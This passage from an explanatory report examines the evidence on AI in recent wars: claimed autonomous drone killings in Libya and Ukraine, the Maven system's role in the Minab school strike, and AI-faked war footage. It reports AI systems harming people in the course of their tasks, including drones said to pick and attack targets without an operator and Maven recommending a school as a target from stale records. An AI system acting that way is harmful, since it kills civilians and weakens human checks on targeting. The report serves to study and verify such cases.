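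The best-known claim of this kind came from a more neutral source, the experts who monitor UN sanctions on Libya. In the report that accompanied the *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), they described how forces of Libya's UN-recognised government drove troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar back from Tripoli in March 2020. ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Red Cross case study, reproduces the main passage. According to that passage, retreating troops and supply convoys came under attack from "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems". The experts' example of an autonomous system was the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor attack drone from the Turkish company STM. They wrote that the autonomous systems had been set up to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the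 munition".

The word "or" leaves open which kind of aircraft carried out any particular attack. The sentence about connectivity describes how the weapons were programmed, and a munition that does not require a link may still have one. The panel also wrote that the attackers "remotely engaged" their targets, which is an odd way to describe a weapon acting without an operator. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the report does not say for certain that such systems killed anyone.

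Another sentence in the report, quoted in a *New York Times* article preserved in the AI Incident Database, is somewhat firmer. It says the retreating soldiers faced "continual harassment" from unmanned combat aircraft "and" lethal autonomous weapons systems. The panel evidently believed that both took part. This does not show that a Kargu-2 picked out a person and attacked without an operator, and the article notes that the 548-page report covered the matter only briefly.

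Others reported the finding with more confidence. Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, from a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, quoted the main passage but replaced the words about unmanned combat aerial vehicles with an ellipsis. This removed the "or" and made the autonomous weapons the definite attackers. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* hedged with "may" in its headline but added deaths that the panel had not clearly reported.

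STM had said that the Kargu uses machine learning to select and engage targets, according to The Independent. After the UN report drew attention, the company denied that the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, as Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports. Both statements could be true if the drone had an autonomous mode that its operators in Libya did not use. But STM had an interest in making both, first to sell drones and then to avoid blame, so neither deserves much weight without records from the drones themselves.

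### The test near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 many outlets reported that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier without a human choosing them. The accounts trace back to one article. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a notice about a professor's comments in the press, identifies it as a *New Scientist* report of 10 June. The report's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

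Kokhanovskyy said that in 2024 ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut and neighbouring Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator mode", searching a defined area and attacking whatever they found. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, he said his company has not repeated the trial.

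If this is accurate, the drones had far more freedom than the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, because people had chosen only an area for them, not a particular building or vehicle. They would clearly fit the description that the UN experts adopted in September 2026. But the evidence is much thinner, because outsiders have neither wreckage nor code to examine. Kokhanovskyy said there was no connection to the drones and no video from them. The count of two dead must therefore have come from another source, perhaps a second drone watching from above or soldiers who reached the site later. Footage from a second drone, with a date and coordinates, would at least let investigators check that the attack happened.

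His motives could count for or against his account. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes him as a professional gamer and wealthy games entrepreneur who now has a drone start-up, and a story about drones that leave everything dead is good advertising. But the story is awkward for his own government. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and that Ukraine officially does not field weapons that select and attack targets without people. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has since said that Ukraine is testing self-targeting systems in Crimea, which makes an earlier trial more plausible but does not corroborate it. A single trial of ten drones would also be consistent with the Institute for the Study of War's finding that neither side was using such drones at scale a year later.

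Others repeated the claim with more certainty. *Line Crossed?* said that a manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings, although the claim was his own, and added "if true" further down. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test*, another AI-generated entry, called it the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing deaths in combat. So far, the claim rests on the account of one man, who has a stake in it and says nobody could watch the event through the drones' own cameras.

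### What would settle a case

Zaporizhzhia is the easiest case to test properly, because Ukraine has recovered computers. Investigators would first need a record of custody: photographs of the module where it fell, the names of everyone who handled it, and its serial number, so that others could tell whether it came from the drone that hit the wall. Markings can also indicate when a module was made. According to The Insider, the markings on the module in the cruise missile indicated that it was made in March 2025, after sweeping Western export restrictions on Russia had begun.

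Custody matters more here because the files were not encrypted, which let the examiners read the module but would also have made it easier for someone to add or change a file. There is no sign that anyone did, but an outside laboratory would still have good reason to ask for an intact, unopened module, or for copies from several drones that different units had recovered on different days. Whoever collected each copy should also give its hash to a third party that day.

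Publishing the code would let anyone check the officials' description, but it would also give other armed groups a working targeting program and reveal to Russia what Ukraine had learned. A reasonable compromise would be to give complete copies to a few laboratories in different countries and publish only the list of target types and the code that turns a recognised object into a steering command. The steering code is essential because a program that recognises tanks but never influences the steering has not chosen a target.

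Onboard logs could show what happened on this flight, which the code cannot. A useful log would record the drone's position several times a second, each object the software recognised and its confidence level, and when the drone stopped following landmarks and began steering towards an object. For the drone of 6 July, such a log might show whether the software had detected a tank before the drone reached the wall. The log may not exist, because there is little reason to keep one on a weapon built to explode, although a team testing new software might want one in case a drone came down intact. *Small Wars Journal* warns that drones without a data link may also leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny.

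Without a log, laboratories could still experiment on the software. They could run it on a similar computer, feed it simulated camera images of the approach to the station, and change the scene. If they moved the tank 20 metres and the software steered to its new position, it was finding the object for itself. If they added a second tank and the software sometimes steered to that one, it was choosing between objects. If it steered to the same point however they changed the scene, it was following coordinates. They could also add cars, water tanks and people and count how often the software mistook them for propane tanks, which would matter for software trained in virtual reality. Other laboratories could repeat these tests with the same files. However, all of them would have to guess the exact flight path and light of 6 July. If small changes in either altered the result, they could report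 only how often the software would have steered to a tank.

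## How did outsiders learn what part AI played in the Minab school strike?

A missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab on 28 February 2026. Within ten days, outsiders had used videos, satellite images and photographs of wreckage to work out that the United States had probably carried out the strike, but nothing left at the site could explain why the missile was aimed there. They learned what part AI may have played only months later, when officials anonymously described an unpublished Pentagon inquiry to reporters.

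### A precise attack on a former part of the base

Video from the scene placed the school beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, but did not show what had hit the building. Supporters of Iran's former monarchy blamed the IRGC, and on 1 March they circulated a screenshot in which the IRGC appeared to confess to bombing the school by mistake. According to New Lines Magazine, Jasper Nathaniel traced the claim to a Telegram channel that supports the monarchy.

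Satellite images were stronger evidence against an Iranian accident. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported*, published on 4 March, used pictures from Planet to show that the attack had also damaged a clinic and other buildings nearby. Jeffrey Lewis, a satellite imagery specialist at Middlebury College, saw "very precise targeting" of almost every building in the compound. NPR later counted seven damaged buildings. A stray rocket would not have left clean strike points on all seven, so the attackers had probably aimed at the school building itself.

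Older satellite images suggested why the school was hit. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis which found that the school had once been part of the base and that a wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016. NPR found the same dates, and also that a wall had gone up around the clinic several years later. Jeffrey Lewis thought American planners might not have updated their target list.

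That was a good inference, because a list of the base's buildings from before 2013 would have included the school. The clinic is weaker evidence for it. A local press report that NPR reviewed showed that the head of the IRGC had opened the clinic in 2025, so even planners with current information could have linked it to the IRGC. Even so, four days after the strike, public images had already suggested the explanation that officials would later give, though nothing in the images pointed to AI.

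### Footage from Iranian state bodies

The first evidence of which weapon was used was a seven-second clip from Mehr, a semi-official Iranian news agency. It showed a missile hitting a building, probably the clinic, while smoke was already rising from the direction of the school. On 8 March Bellingcat identified the missile as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that no other party to the war is known to have.

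Several teams checked the clip because it came from a government that wanted to blame the United States. Bellingcat compared trees, walls, power poles and cables with satellite images, used shadows to check the time of day, and looked for signs of AI generation or editing. Its head of research told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that it found no such signs (Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero, 2026, *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls' school*). Frankel, reporting for the Associated Press (AP), describes a separate check that matched a flat-roofed building, power lines and vehicles. *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that NPR traced the camera to a housing development under construction across the street and matched the sign at the clinic's entrance.

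These checks confirmed the location in the clip but not that the missile was real. The clip showed a missile hitting a clinic that really was damaged, but this was weaker evidence than it would have been earlier, because NPR had reported the damage before Bellingcat published its analysis. A second view of the same impact appeared later in March and made forgery less likely, although it too came from the Iranian state.

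Iran's state broadcaster also published photographs of missile fragments near the school. The *New York Times* found a Defense Department code on them and matched a contract number to a Tomahawk contract. This is strong evidence of what the fragments were, but Bellingcat could not verify where they were found, and Tomahawks had also hit other buildings in the complex.

### Two waves

On 27 March, Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* analysed two more videos, both released by Iran's foreign ministry. The table lists them alongside the Mehr clip.

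| Footage | Camera position | What it shows | Time estimated from shadows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry's first video | Just over 2.5 km away, probably at an electric substation | At least 10 impacts in 50 seconds, one of them in the area around the school | 10:30–11:30 |
| Ministry's second video | About 2 km south-east of the school | Three Tomahawks hitting the clinic and two IRGC buildings | No separate estimate, but one impact is the same as in the Mehr clip |
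| Mehr clip | Across the street from the compound | One Tomahawk hitting a building | 13:30–14:30 |

The order of the clips is more certain than their exact times. The sun was highest over Minab at about 11:54 that day, so shadows pointed west of north in the first video and east of north in the Mehr clip. Between the midpoints of the two time ranges, the shadows turn by nearly 70 degrees, which would be hard to misread. If the ranges are right, the clips were at least two hours apart. Bellingcat claimed a gap of at least one hour, which sensibly allowed for error.

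The first video could not show the moment a missile hit the school. The fourth explosion, 14 seconds in, was in the right area, but an IRGC building about 100 metres from the school was also damaged. From the camera's position, the two buildings were roughly one behind the other, so the explosion could have been at either.

Bellingcat therefore turned to a Telegram video of the smouldering school and the damaged IRGC building. Shadows in the video show that it was filmed around the same time as the first ministry video, so a missile had hit the school before the afternoon attack. Witnesses' accounts also place the strike before that attack. AP (2026) reports that teachers began phoning parents after bombs fell on Tehran at about 9:40. One father collected his son, drove towards a supermarket and heard explosions ten minutes later. According to the *Times*, the first social media posts about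 the strikes appeared just after 11:30.

The finding made the school strike harder to attribute. Bellingcat identified Tomahawks in the afternoon footage, but the school was already burning by then. NPR had thought that the missile in the Mehr clip struck "shortly after" the one that hit the school, which suggested a single attack. Because the strikes were at least an hour apart, investigators had to rely more on other evidence that the same country had carried out both waves. The fragments helped, as did the school's location in southern Iran, where American forces were operating. Israel's military had also told Human Rights Watch (2026) that it was not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area. Together these made American responsibility very likely, though no published image showed a recognisable Tomahawk hitting the school.

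The ministry had also edited its material. The second video contained annotations, pauses and two places where frames seemed to be out of order. Bellingcat treated these as minor glitches, and they do not change where the video shows the missiles landing. Bellingcat asked the ministry for a longer version of the first video, which might have shown which building the fourth missile hit, but had received no reply when it published.

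### The denials and the first leak

On 7 March, President Trump blamed Iran for the strike, telling reporters, "They have no accuracy whatsoever." Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that the US was investigating but that only Iran targets civilians. When PolitiFact asked for evidence, the White House pointed to Trump's later remark that other countries, including Iran, use Tomahawks. Japan, Britain, Australia and the Netherlands do have them, but none was fighting in the war. Online, some people claimed that AI had generated a photograph of the children's graves.

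On 10 March Hegseth said that open source was "not the place to determine what did or did not happen". The next day, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) cited two unnamed US officials who said the military's own preliminary finding was that the United States was responsible. One called the strike a "targeting error" in which the military had mistaken the school for part of the base. One of the officials said that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the region, had used long-outdated coordinates from another defence agency.

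The leak removed most of the doubt about who carried out the strike, because these officials had access to strike records and the finding went against their own side's interest. It also supported the theory that the target list was outdated, but it included nothing about AI.

Trump did not change his position. In June he told reporters that he had not read the Pentagon's report and that "I don't think it was us". Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, came closest to an official admission. According to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), he said on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) describes the finding more loosely, as a correlation with American strikes on military sites nearby.

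### How many people died

The first victim counts came from Iranian officials and media, and independent observers could not visit the site. AP reported that many body parts were unrecognisable and that families feared retribution for speaking out. The government also made the number 168 a symbol, and Iran's football team wore pins marked "#168" at the World Cup. Airwars spent months identifying victims by name from open sources, and AP published the results on 1 July.

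| Who counted | When | Killed | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Crescent, cited by New Lines Magazine | 28 February, then 1 March | At least 108, then 153 | Not given |
| Iranian state media, cited by NPR and AP | Early March | 165, later 168 | Most of the dead |
| Iranian media, cited by Bellingcat | March | At least 175 | Not given |
| Minab's prosecutor, cited by Shalev | By September | 156 | 120 |
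| Airwars, cited by AP | By July | 157 to 168 | 123 of the 157 it named |

A UN fact-finding mission on Iran later gave the same figures as Airwars: 157 dead, including 123 children. UN News (2026) reported that the mission's chair had spoken in March of more than 168 killed. Airwars's list of names is the best basis for a figure because others can check each entry, and the prosecutor's total is only one lower. But Airwars kept 168 as its upper limit because some victims may still be missing from the list.

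### Maven and the 2019 note

The American military had not hidden its use of AI in the war. In March Cooper praised "advanced AI tools" for helping commanders decide faster than the enemy could react. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the Maven Smart System helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven, an intelligence and command platform from the American company Palantir, is a decision-support system in this report's terms. These facts made it plausible that Maven had processed the school as a target, but they did not show that it had.

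People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg about AI's part in the strike. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), they said that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and that Maven recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. Some CENTCOM staff trusted these recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes.

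A Chinese summary of the September report, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), describes how the correct information got lost. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed use and recorded this in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Seven years later, some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets, but it evidently did not do so for the school.

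In July, an American official had told AP much the same about the analyst. The agreement is reassuring, but both accounts come from unnamed officials who knew about the same inquiry and may be the same people.

Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. The reply is consistent with Bloomberg's account and suggests that staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility. Whether that was mainly the users' mistake depends on what Palantir and the military had told them about the software. The best evidence of that would be the training material and contract terms.

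It is also unclear what "recommended" means. Maven may have assessed the school by analysing several kinds of data and ranked it highly, or it may simply have displayed a target that people had entered years before. If it only displayed the target, the software did little more than a shared spreadsheet would have done, though it worked faster.

### Would the strike have happened without Maven?

Staff working by hand from the same database would also have found an IRGC facility listed at that location. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon specialist in civilian harm, told Turse that reliance on outdated imagery was common. On this view, the main cause was the old record, which Maven passed on.

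The better argument that Maven mattered is that staff may have relied on it to warn them about old data instead of examining recent images of the site themselves. If so, the software contributed to the deaths even though it worked as designed. Speed may also have contributed. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that unchallenged false assumptions often cause such deaths, and that AI which copies existing military tasks can "speed up that type of error". Neither argument shows what happened with this building. To establish that, investigators would need to know who reviewed it, what they looked at and for how long.

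Other safeguards failed for reasons that had little to do with software. Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about their role. Bryant told AP that the cuts had stopped his former office's work on the military's no-strike lists, which record schools, hospitals and other protected sites. A correct entry on such a list might have saved the school, whether or not the military used Maven.

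In two further accounts, human decisions play a larger part. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, CNN reported that senior commanders ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence for the sake of "expediency". If so, people disregarded the kind of warning that some staff expected from Maven. The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's finding that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. An old record and a report about a commander could both have contributed, but the report would give planners a reason, independent of Maven's list, to choose the building.

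David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed AI had helped with targeting and that a person had made the final decision. He offered no records to support this. His assessment is probably right, since Bloomberg's sources also described software that informed a human decision and did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. But a person's approval shows little about how closely they examined the proposal.

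### The UN finding and the unpublished inquiry

On 17 September, the UN mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the experts concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and rejected the possibility that a missile had strayed from the base. They did not conclude that American forces knew children were inside. In their view, the failure to check the target went "beyond mere negligence" and was reckless because the attackers knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building.

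The mission's finding is not fully independent of the earlier investigations. The passage Anzalone quotes on the likely cause cites "credible civil society organizations" that blamed outdated intelligence, and such groups had worked largely from open sources. Amnesty International, for example, used video, satellite images and interviews with three people who had direct information about Minab. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. The White House called the council that appointed the mission "unserious", and the State Department rejected the findings.

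The Pentagon's findings remain secret. The military gave the inquiry to a general from outside CENTCOM, who submitted findings in April, according to CNN's sources. CENTCOM then kept them for further work on mistakes that went back years. In June the inquiry was in its "final stages", according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). On 13 July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

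CNN also reported that by early July nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows such a strike, and that CENTCOM had restricted access to the interviews. One source said the review had not been ordered because it could not run at the same time as the independent inquiry. In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

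### What public material could prove

Public videos and satellite images established the first of the four claims an investigation may try to prove. They showed that an attack destroyed the school on 28 February, and shadows indicated that the attack happened in the late morning. The public evidence for the second claim, that the weapon was American, was strong but circumstantial. Officials with access to military records confirmed that claim.

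The third claim, that an AI system took part in choosing this target, depends on insiders. Public statements showed that the military was using Maven, and satellite images suggested that the target list was outdated, but only people with knowledge of the inquiry could connect Maven to the school. Their account is credible because it is detailed and partly matches what the images had already suggested, but no outsider has been able to check it against a document.

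Nobody has publicly proved the fourth claim, that Maven caused the harm. The most useful record would be the school's entry in Maven, which would show where the data came from, when the software first proposed the site, and what each reviewer opened before approving it. Comparing that entry with the target lists from before Maven would show whether the military had already planned to attack the building.

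## How has synthetic media been used in recent wars, and whom did it deceive?

When Bellingcat checked the missile clip from Minab for signs of AI, generated videos of the same war had already gone viral. AI can also change one detail of a real recording, and much false war footage involves no AI at all. Each of these three kinds of footage is missed by a different check.

| Kind of fake | What is false | Check it gets past | Check that can expose it |
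|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly generated scene | Everything | Search for an older copy | Comparison with the real place |
| Real footage with something added or removed | One person or object | Geolocation | Scale, movement, a second camera |
| AI-sharpened photograph | Fine detail | Geolocation | The blurrier original |
| Fake satellite image | Usually the damage | Comparison of roads and coastlines | An image from another provider |
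| Old or video-game footage | The caption | Tests for AI | Search for an older copy, geolocation |

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, people posted invented scenes of a ruined central Tel Aviv, shot-down F-35 jets and protests that never happened, according to EDMO's *The first AI war*. EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory, runs a network of fact-checking organisations. One of the first such posts to go viral came from the X account of the *Tehran Times*, an Iranian newspaper. Anyone who knows central Tel Aviv can refute a picture of it in ruins, but a forger can prevent this kind of check by showing no recognisable place. DW's *Fact check* (2025) examined clips of weeping Ukrainian conscripts, one of whom sits in the back of a military vehicle, with no street visible to compare with a real one. The forger mistakenly had him give his age as 23, below Ukraine's minimum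 conscription age of 25.

Fake satellite images are usually made from real ones. In March 2026 the *Tehran Times* published before-and-after pictures of what it called an American radar in Qatar. According to Strick, DW found that the pictures showed a US naval base in Bahrain. It also found that the "before" picture was genuine and that AI had generated the "after". Other satellite images showed that an Iranian attack had damaged the base. An analyst who trusted the fake would have been right that Iran had hit an American base, but wrong about the country and the extent of the damage.

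Forgers can alter satellite and aerial images without AI. In May 2025 someone doctored a satellite image to make it look as if Pakistan had damaged India's Adampur airbase, and the imagery analyst Damien Symon exposed the forgery by checking recent images. Altered images can also hide things. In 2013 Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported that an aerial photograph he had bought of Volkel, a Dutch airbase, showed trees, fields and invented roads in place of a weapons storage area. Even an image bought from a supplier may therefore have been altered.

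Miscaptioning existing footage takes the least effort. AFP's *'Narrative war'* (2026) reports that pro-Iranian accounts posted old videos in the first days of the 2026 war to exaggerate the damage from Iran's missiles. Other images came from the military video game Arma 3, according to the Persian fact-checking site Factnameh, cited by Euronews (2026).

### A soldier three metres wide

On 27 July 2026 the Telegram channel Divgen, which has more than 75,000 subscribers, posted drone footage of a man holding a Russian flag on the edge of Bilyi Kolodiaz, in Ukraine's Kharkiv region. The channel, citing its "own sources", said that the third battalion of Russia's 127th Motorised Rifle Regiment and other troops had finished capturing the settlement.

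GeoConfirmed, an open-source research project, matched the footage to the area around Bilyi Kolodiaz, so the background was real. Its analysts then examined the man, who at one point disappears for no visible reason, followed by the flag. According to The Insider, a researcher who posts as Playfra compared the video with a satellite image and found that the man was about three metres wide. Analysts make this kind of estimate by measuring a roof or road in the satellite image and using it as a scale for anything beside it in the video. A man's shoulders are about half a metre across, so the figure was about six times too wide. Perspective cannot explain the difference, because a man standing next to a building is about as far from the drone as the building is.

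The two flaws together leave little doubt that someone added the soldier. They are weaker evidence that AI was used, since an editor could have made the same mistakes pasting him in by hand. DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping project, showed the whole settlement under Ukrainian control, but a Ukrainian source would be expected to dispute a Russian advance. Russian sources also called the video a fake, which is stronger evidence.

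The consequences are less certain. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) relays a claim made on 30 July by a source that reports on Russia's Northern Grouping of Forces. The source said that the grouping's commander, Colonel General Yevgeny Nikiforov, had dismissed the commanders of the 127th Regiment and its first battalion over the clip. Divgen had credited the third battalion, not the first, which is a reason to want a second source but does not refute the report. Anatoliy Radov, a Russian military blogger, suggested that the original footage came from a private chat used by the unit's commander and was altered later. If so, the forger had access to that chat or to someone in it.

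A week after the clip appeared, Russia's defence ministry announced the "liberation" of Bilyi Kolodiaz, despite the clip's exposure and the reported dismissals. Ukraine's General Staff said that Russian troops were still 10 kilometres away.

### From flags to a claimed strike

AI had been used to simulate Russian captures before this clip, which GeoConfirmed called the first case. ISW dates the first altered flag video it saw to 11 June, and Khomenko's *Russia Turns to AI-Made "Victory Videos" as Battlefield Gains in Ukraine Stall* cites an ISW assessment from 11 May that already described AI-generated flag-raisings. Four days before the Divgen post, a pro-war Russian channel mocked a commander over a flag-bearer whose legs did not reach the ground.

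ISW suspected AI alteration in at least 35 clips from June to August (eight in June, at least 13 in July and at least 14 in August). Commercial detection software rated at least 10 of them as altered with high confidence. The rest depend more on analysts' judgement of visible flaws, so "35 suspected clips" is the accurate description. *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of a *Financial Times* article, instead describes them as "35 distinct deepfake videos".

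These clips exploit the way outsiders map the front. When a soldier raises a flag at an identifiable spot, mappers have some evidence that his side has reached it. Since at least September 2025, Russian soldiers had been slipping into places their army did not hold and raising flags for the camera, at great risk. A forger can fake the same scene without that risk, using only drone footage of the town. ISW thinks Russian sources probably film front-line settlements specifically to supply AI models with material. Several bloggers attached maps to altered clips to help viewers geolocate them.

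Geolocation therefore identifies the correct place, which makes the clip more convincing. ISW advises examining the soldiers and flags instead. The forgers make this difficult by zooming, panning and cutting so that each figure is visible only briefly. Some errors can still be seen, such as a flag that melts into a roof in one video from August.

The altered footage may often have been meant for the Russian command. ISW suggests that some units published it to persuade superiors that they had met deadlines. It saw no sign of a central programme. One blogger claimed that the 36th Motorised Rifle Brigade had captured seven settlements more than 10 kilometres ahead of the Russian front line. In October, field commanders told President Putin that they had taken Dobropillia, and the defence ministry circulated a video of a soldier waving a flag from a ruined building there. Ruslan Leviev, head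 of the open-source investigation group Conflict Intelligence Team, noticed that the flag suddenly seemed to be attached to its pole by the opposite edge. He said that compression could not explain this. Ukraine still held the town nearly three weeks after Putin announced its capture.

The false reports may have deceived Putin, but it is much harder to show that the videos did. A source told the *Financial Times* that officers boasted of captures to their superiors, who boasted to theirs, and they did not need video to do this. Altered clips may also have been meant to influence Washington. Russian sources posted at least four suspected or assessed fakes from Kostiantynivka on 3 and 4 July, and a Kremlin aide said that Putin had emphasised the town's capture in a call with President Trump on the 4th. ISW thinks this was part of an effort to shape American perceptions, though the timing does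 not show that anyone in Washington saw or believed the clips.

A second report of a dismissal came on 5 December, when the military analyst Rob Lee said that Russia had removed a regiment commander in the Dobropillia area, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026). ISW cautioned that the report, even if true, may describe an isolated case.

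In November the fakes moved closer to the kind of event that accountability investigators study. On the 15th, a Russian blogger posted a clip that he said showed a Russian artillery strike in Druzhkivka by the 3rd Army Corps. *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026) reports that ISW cited the clip as AI-doctored. A faked strike is harder to refute than a faked flag-raising, which mappers can eventually check against who holds the town. No one has to hold the ground after a strike, and a town near the front will often have real damage that the video seems to explain.

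Five days earlier, the defence ministry had published a video that it said showed troops of the same corps clearing mines in Kostiantynivka. An analyst who posts as Bielitz found that it showed Toretsk and Pivnichne, according to The Insider's *Russia's MoD uses footage from other locations to show alleged demining* (2026). Ordinary geolocation was enough to identify the towns because the footage was real.

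### Counting fakes in the Iran wars

Published totals for the Iran wars measure different things. EDMO's *Israel-Iran war* (2025) and a later EDMO brief (2026) count articles by fact-checkers in its network. Thompson's *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online* (*New York Times*, 2026) counts distinct AI-generated images and videos. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* gives a rough figure for views of AI-generated videos of invented attacks. Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* gives the number of views for what the company considers a coordinated pro-Iranian campaign.

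| Source | Period | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDMO | June 2025 | Articles by 31 organisations | 212 of 1,502 (14%) about the Israel–Iran war |
| EDMO | March 2026 | Articles by 34 organisations | 665 of 1,690 (39%) about the Iran war |
| Thompson | Two weeks to 13 March 2026 | Different AI-made images and videos | Over 110 |
| Brookings | First two weeks of the 2026 war | Views of AI-generated videos of invented attacks | Millions |
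| Cyabra | Under two weeks in 2026 | Views of one campaign | Over 145 million |

Fact-checkers published about 12 articles a day about the earlier war in June 2025 and about 21 a day about the later war in March 2026. The monthly total roughly tripled, but that overstates the change because the earlier war began on 13 June and so covered only 18 days of that month, while the later war lasted all of March. Several organisations may also have written about the same fake in different languages.

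None of these totals shows what share of false footage was AI-generated. EDMO's 39% is the share of articles that were about the war, regardless of the method of deception, and Thompson counted only AI-made items. EDMO announced in its headline for June 2025 that AI-generated content was leading the false news for the first time. Old footage with new captions was evidently still common in 2026, but it is unclear whether it outnumbered AI-generated footage.

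There is better evidence that AI fakes became more numerous. On the fifth day of the 2026 war, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, said the war might already have broken the record for viral AI-generated images and videos, according to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*. He has followed such fakes closely for years, but he was giving his impression, not a count.

Platforms had been paying some of the people who spread this material. X shares revenue with users according to how many impressions their posts get, which rewards dramatic footage whether or not it is real. In March 2026 X said it would suspend accounts from revenue sharing for 90 days, or permanently, if they posted AI-generated war footage without disclosing it, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), which cites AP. This policy gives people who post for money a reason to stop,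 but it doesn't deter governments that post for influence or cover old videos of other wars.

X and Meta also now rely more on users to correct false posts. Brookings points out that a company can move its own moderators to a sudden crisis but cannot direct users the same way.

Companies can withdraw their video generators, but forgers can switch to others. Detection software linked Russia's altered clips to OpenAI's Sora and ByteDance's Seedance. OpenAI had closed Sora's website and app in April 2026, before most of those clips appeared, and reportedly planned to end access for outside developers on 24 September. ISW expected Russian sources to continue using Seedance or other models. The Druzhkivka clip appeared seven weeks after 24 September.

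### The film studio in Kyiv

The clearest case of a fake misleading an open-source analyst did not involve an invented event. On the evening of 15 June 2026, AMK_Mapping, a Telegram channel that analyses the war in Ukraine, posted a photograph of wreckage at the Dovzhenko Film Studio in Kyiv. The channel's author thought it showed the wings of FP-1s, Ukrainian long-range attack drones, and inferred that Ukraine had been storing weapons at a civilian site. The claim was serious because storing weapons in a building can make it a lawful target.

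The Monexus' *When the frame is the story* (2026) uses the channel's posts to reconstruct what happened. The first appeared at 21:19 UTC. By 21:55 the author was stating outright that the studio stored drones. At 22:34 he began to retract the claim, saying that someone had used AI to enlarge and sharpen the image and that he had taken it from Ukrainian media without verifying it. By 23:23 he had deleted the posts, but others had already copied them. The Monexus judged that the correction reached only a fraction of the original audience.

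An AI sharpening program fills in detail that the camera did not record. If it makes a picture four times as wide and four times as high, it produces 16 pixels for each original one and estimates most of them from patterns in its training pictures. A blurred strip of metal can acquire the crisp edge of a wing, and a missile fragment might show a clear part number that was never on the metal. To read a marking, an investigator needs the least processed copy of the picture or a second photograph of the same object.

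The analyst's admission is credible because it was embarrassing, but The Monexus cites no source besides his channel. It is unclear who sharpened the picture and whether that person meant to deceive anyone. The retraction also did not establish that there were no drones at the studio. The original claim was weak even if the wings were real, since they could have come from a drone that crashed there. The analyst accepted the detail as real and then concluded too much from it, and the sharper picture probably made the second mistake easier.

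### Who was deceived?

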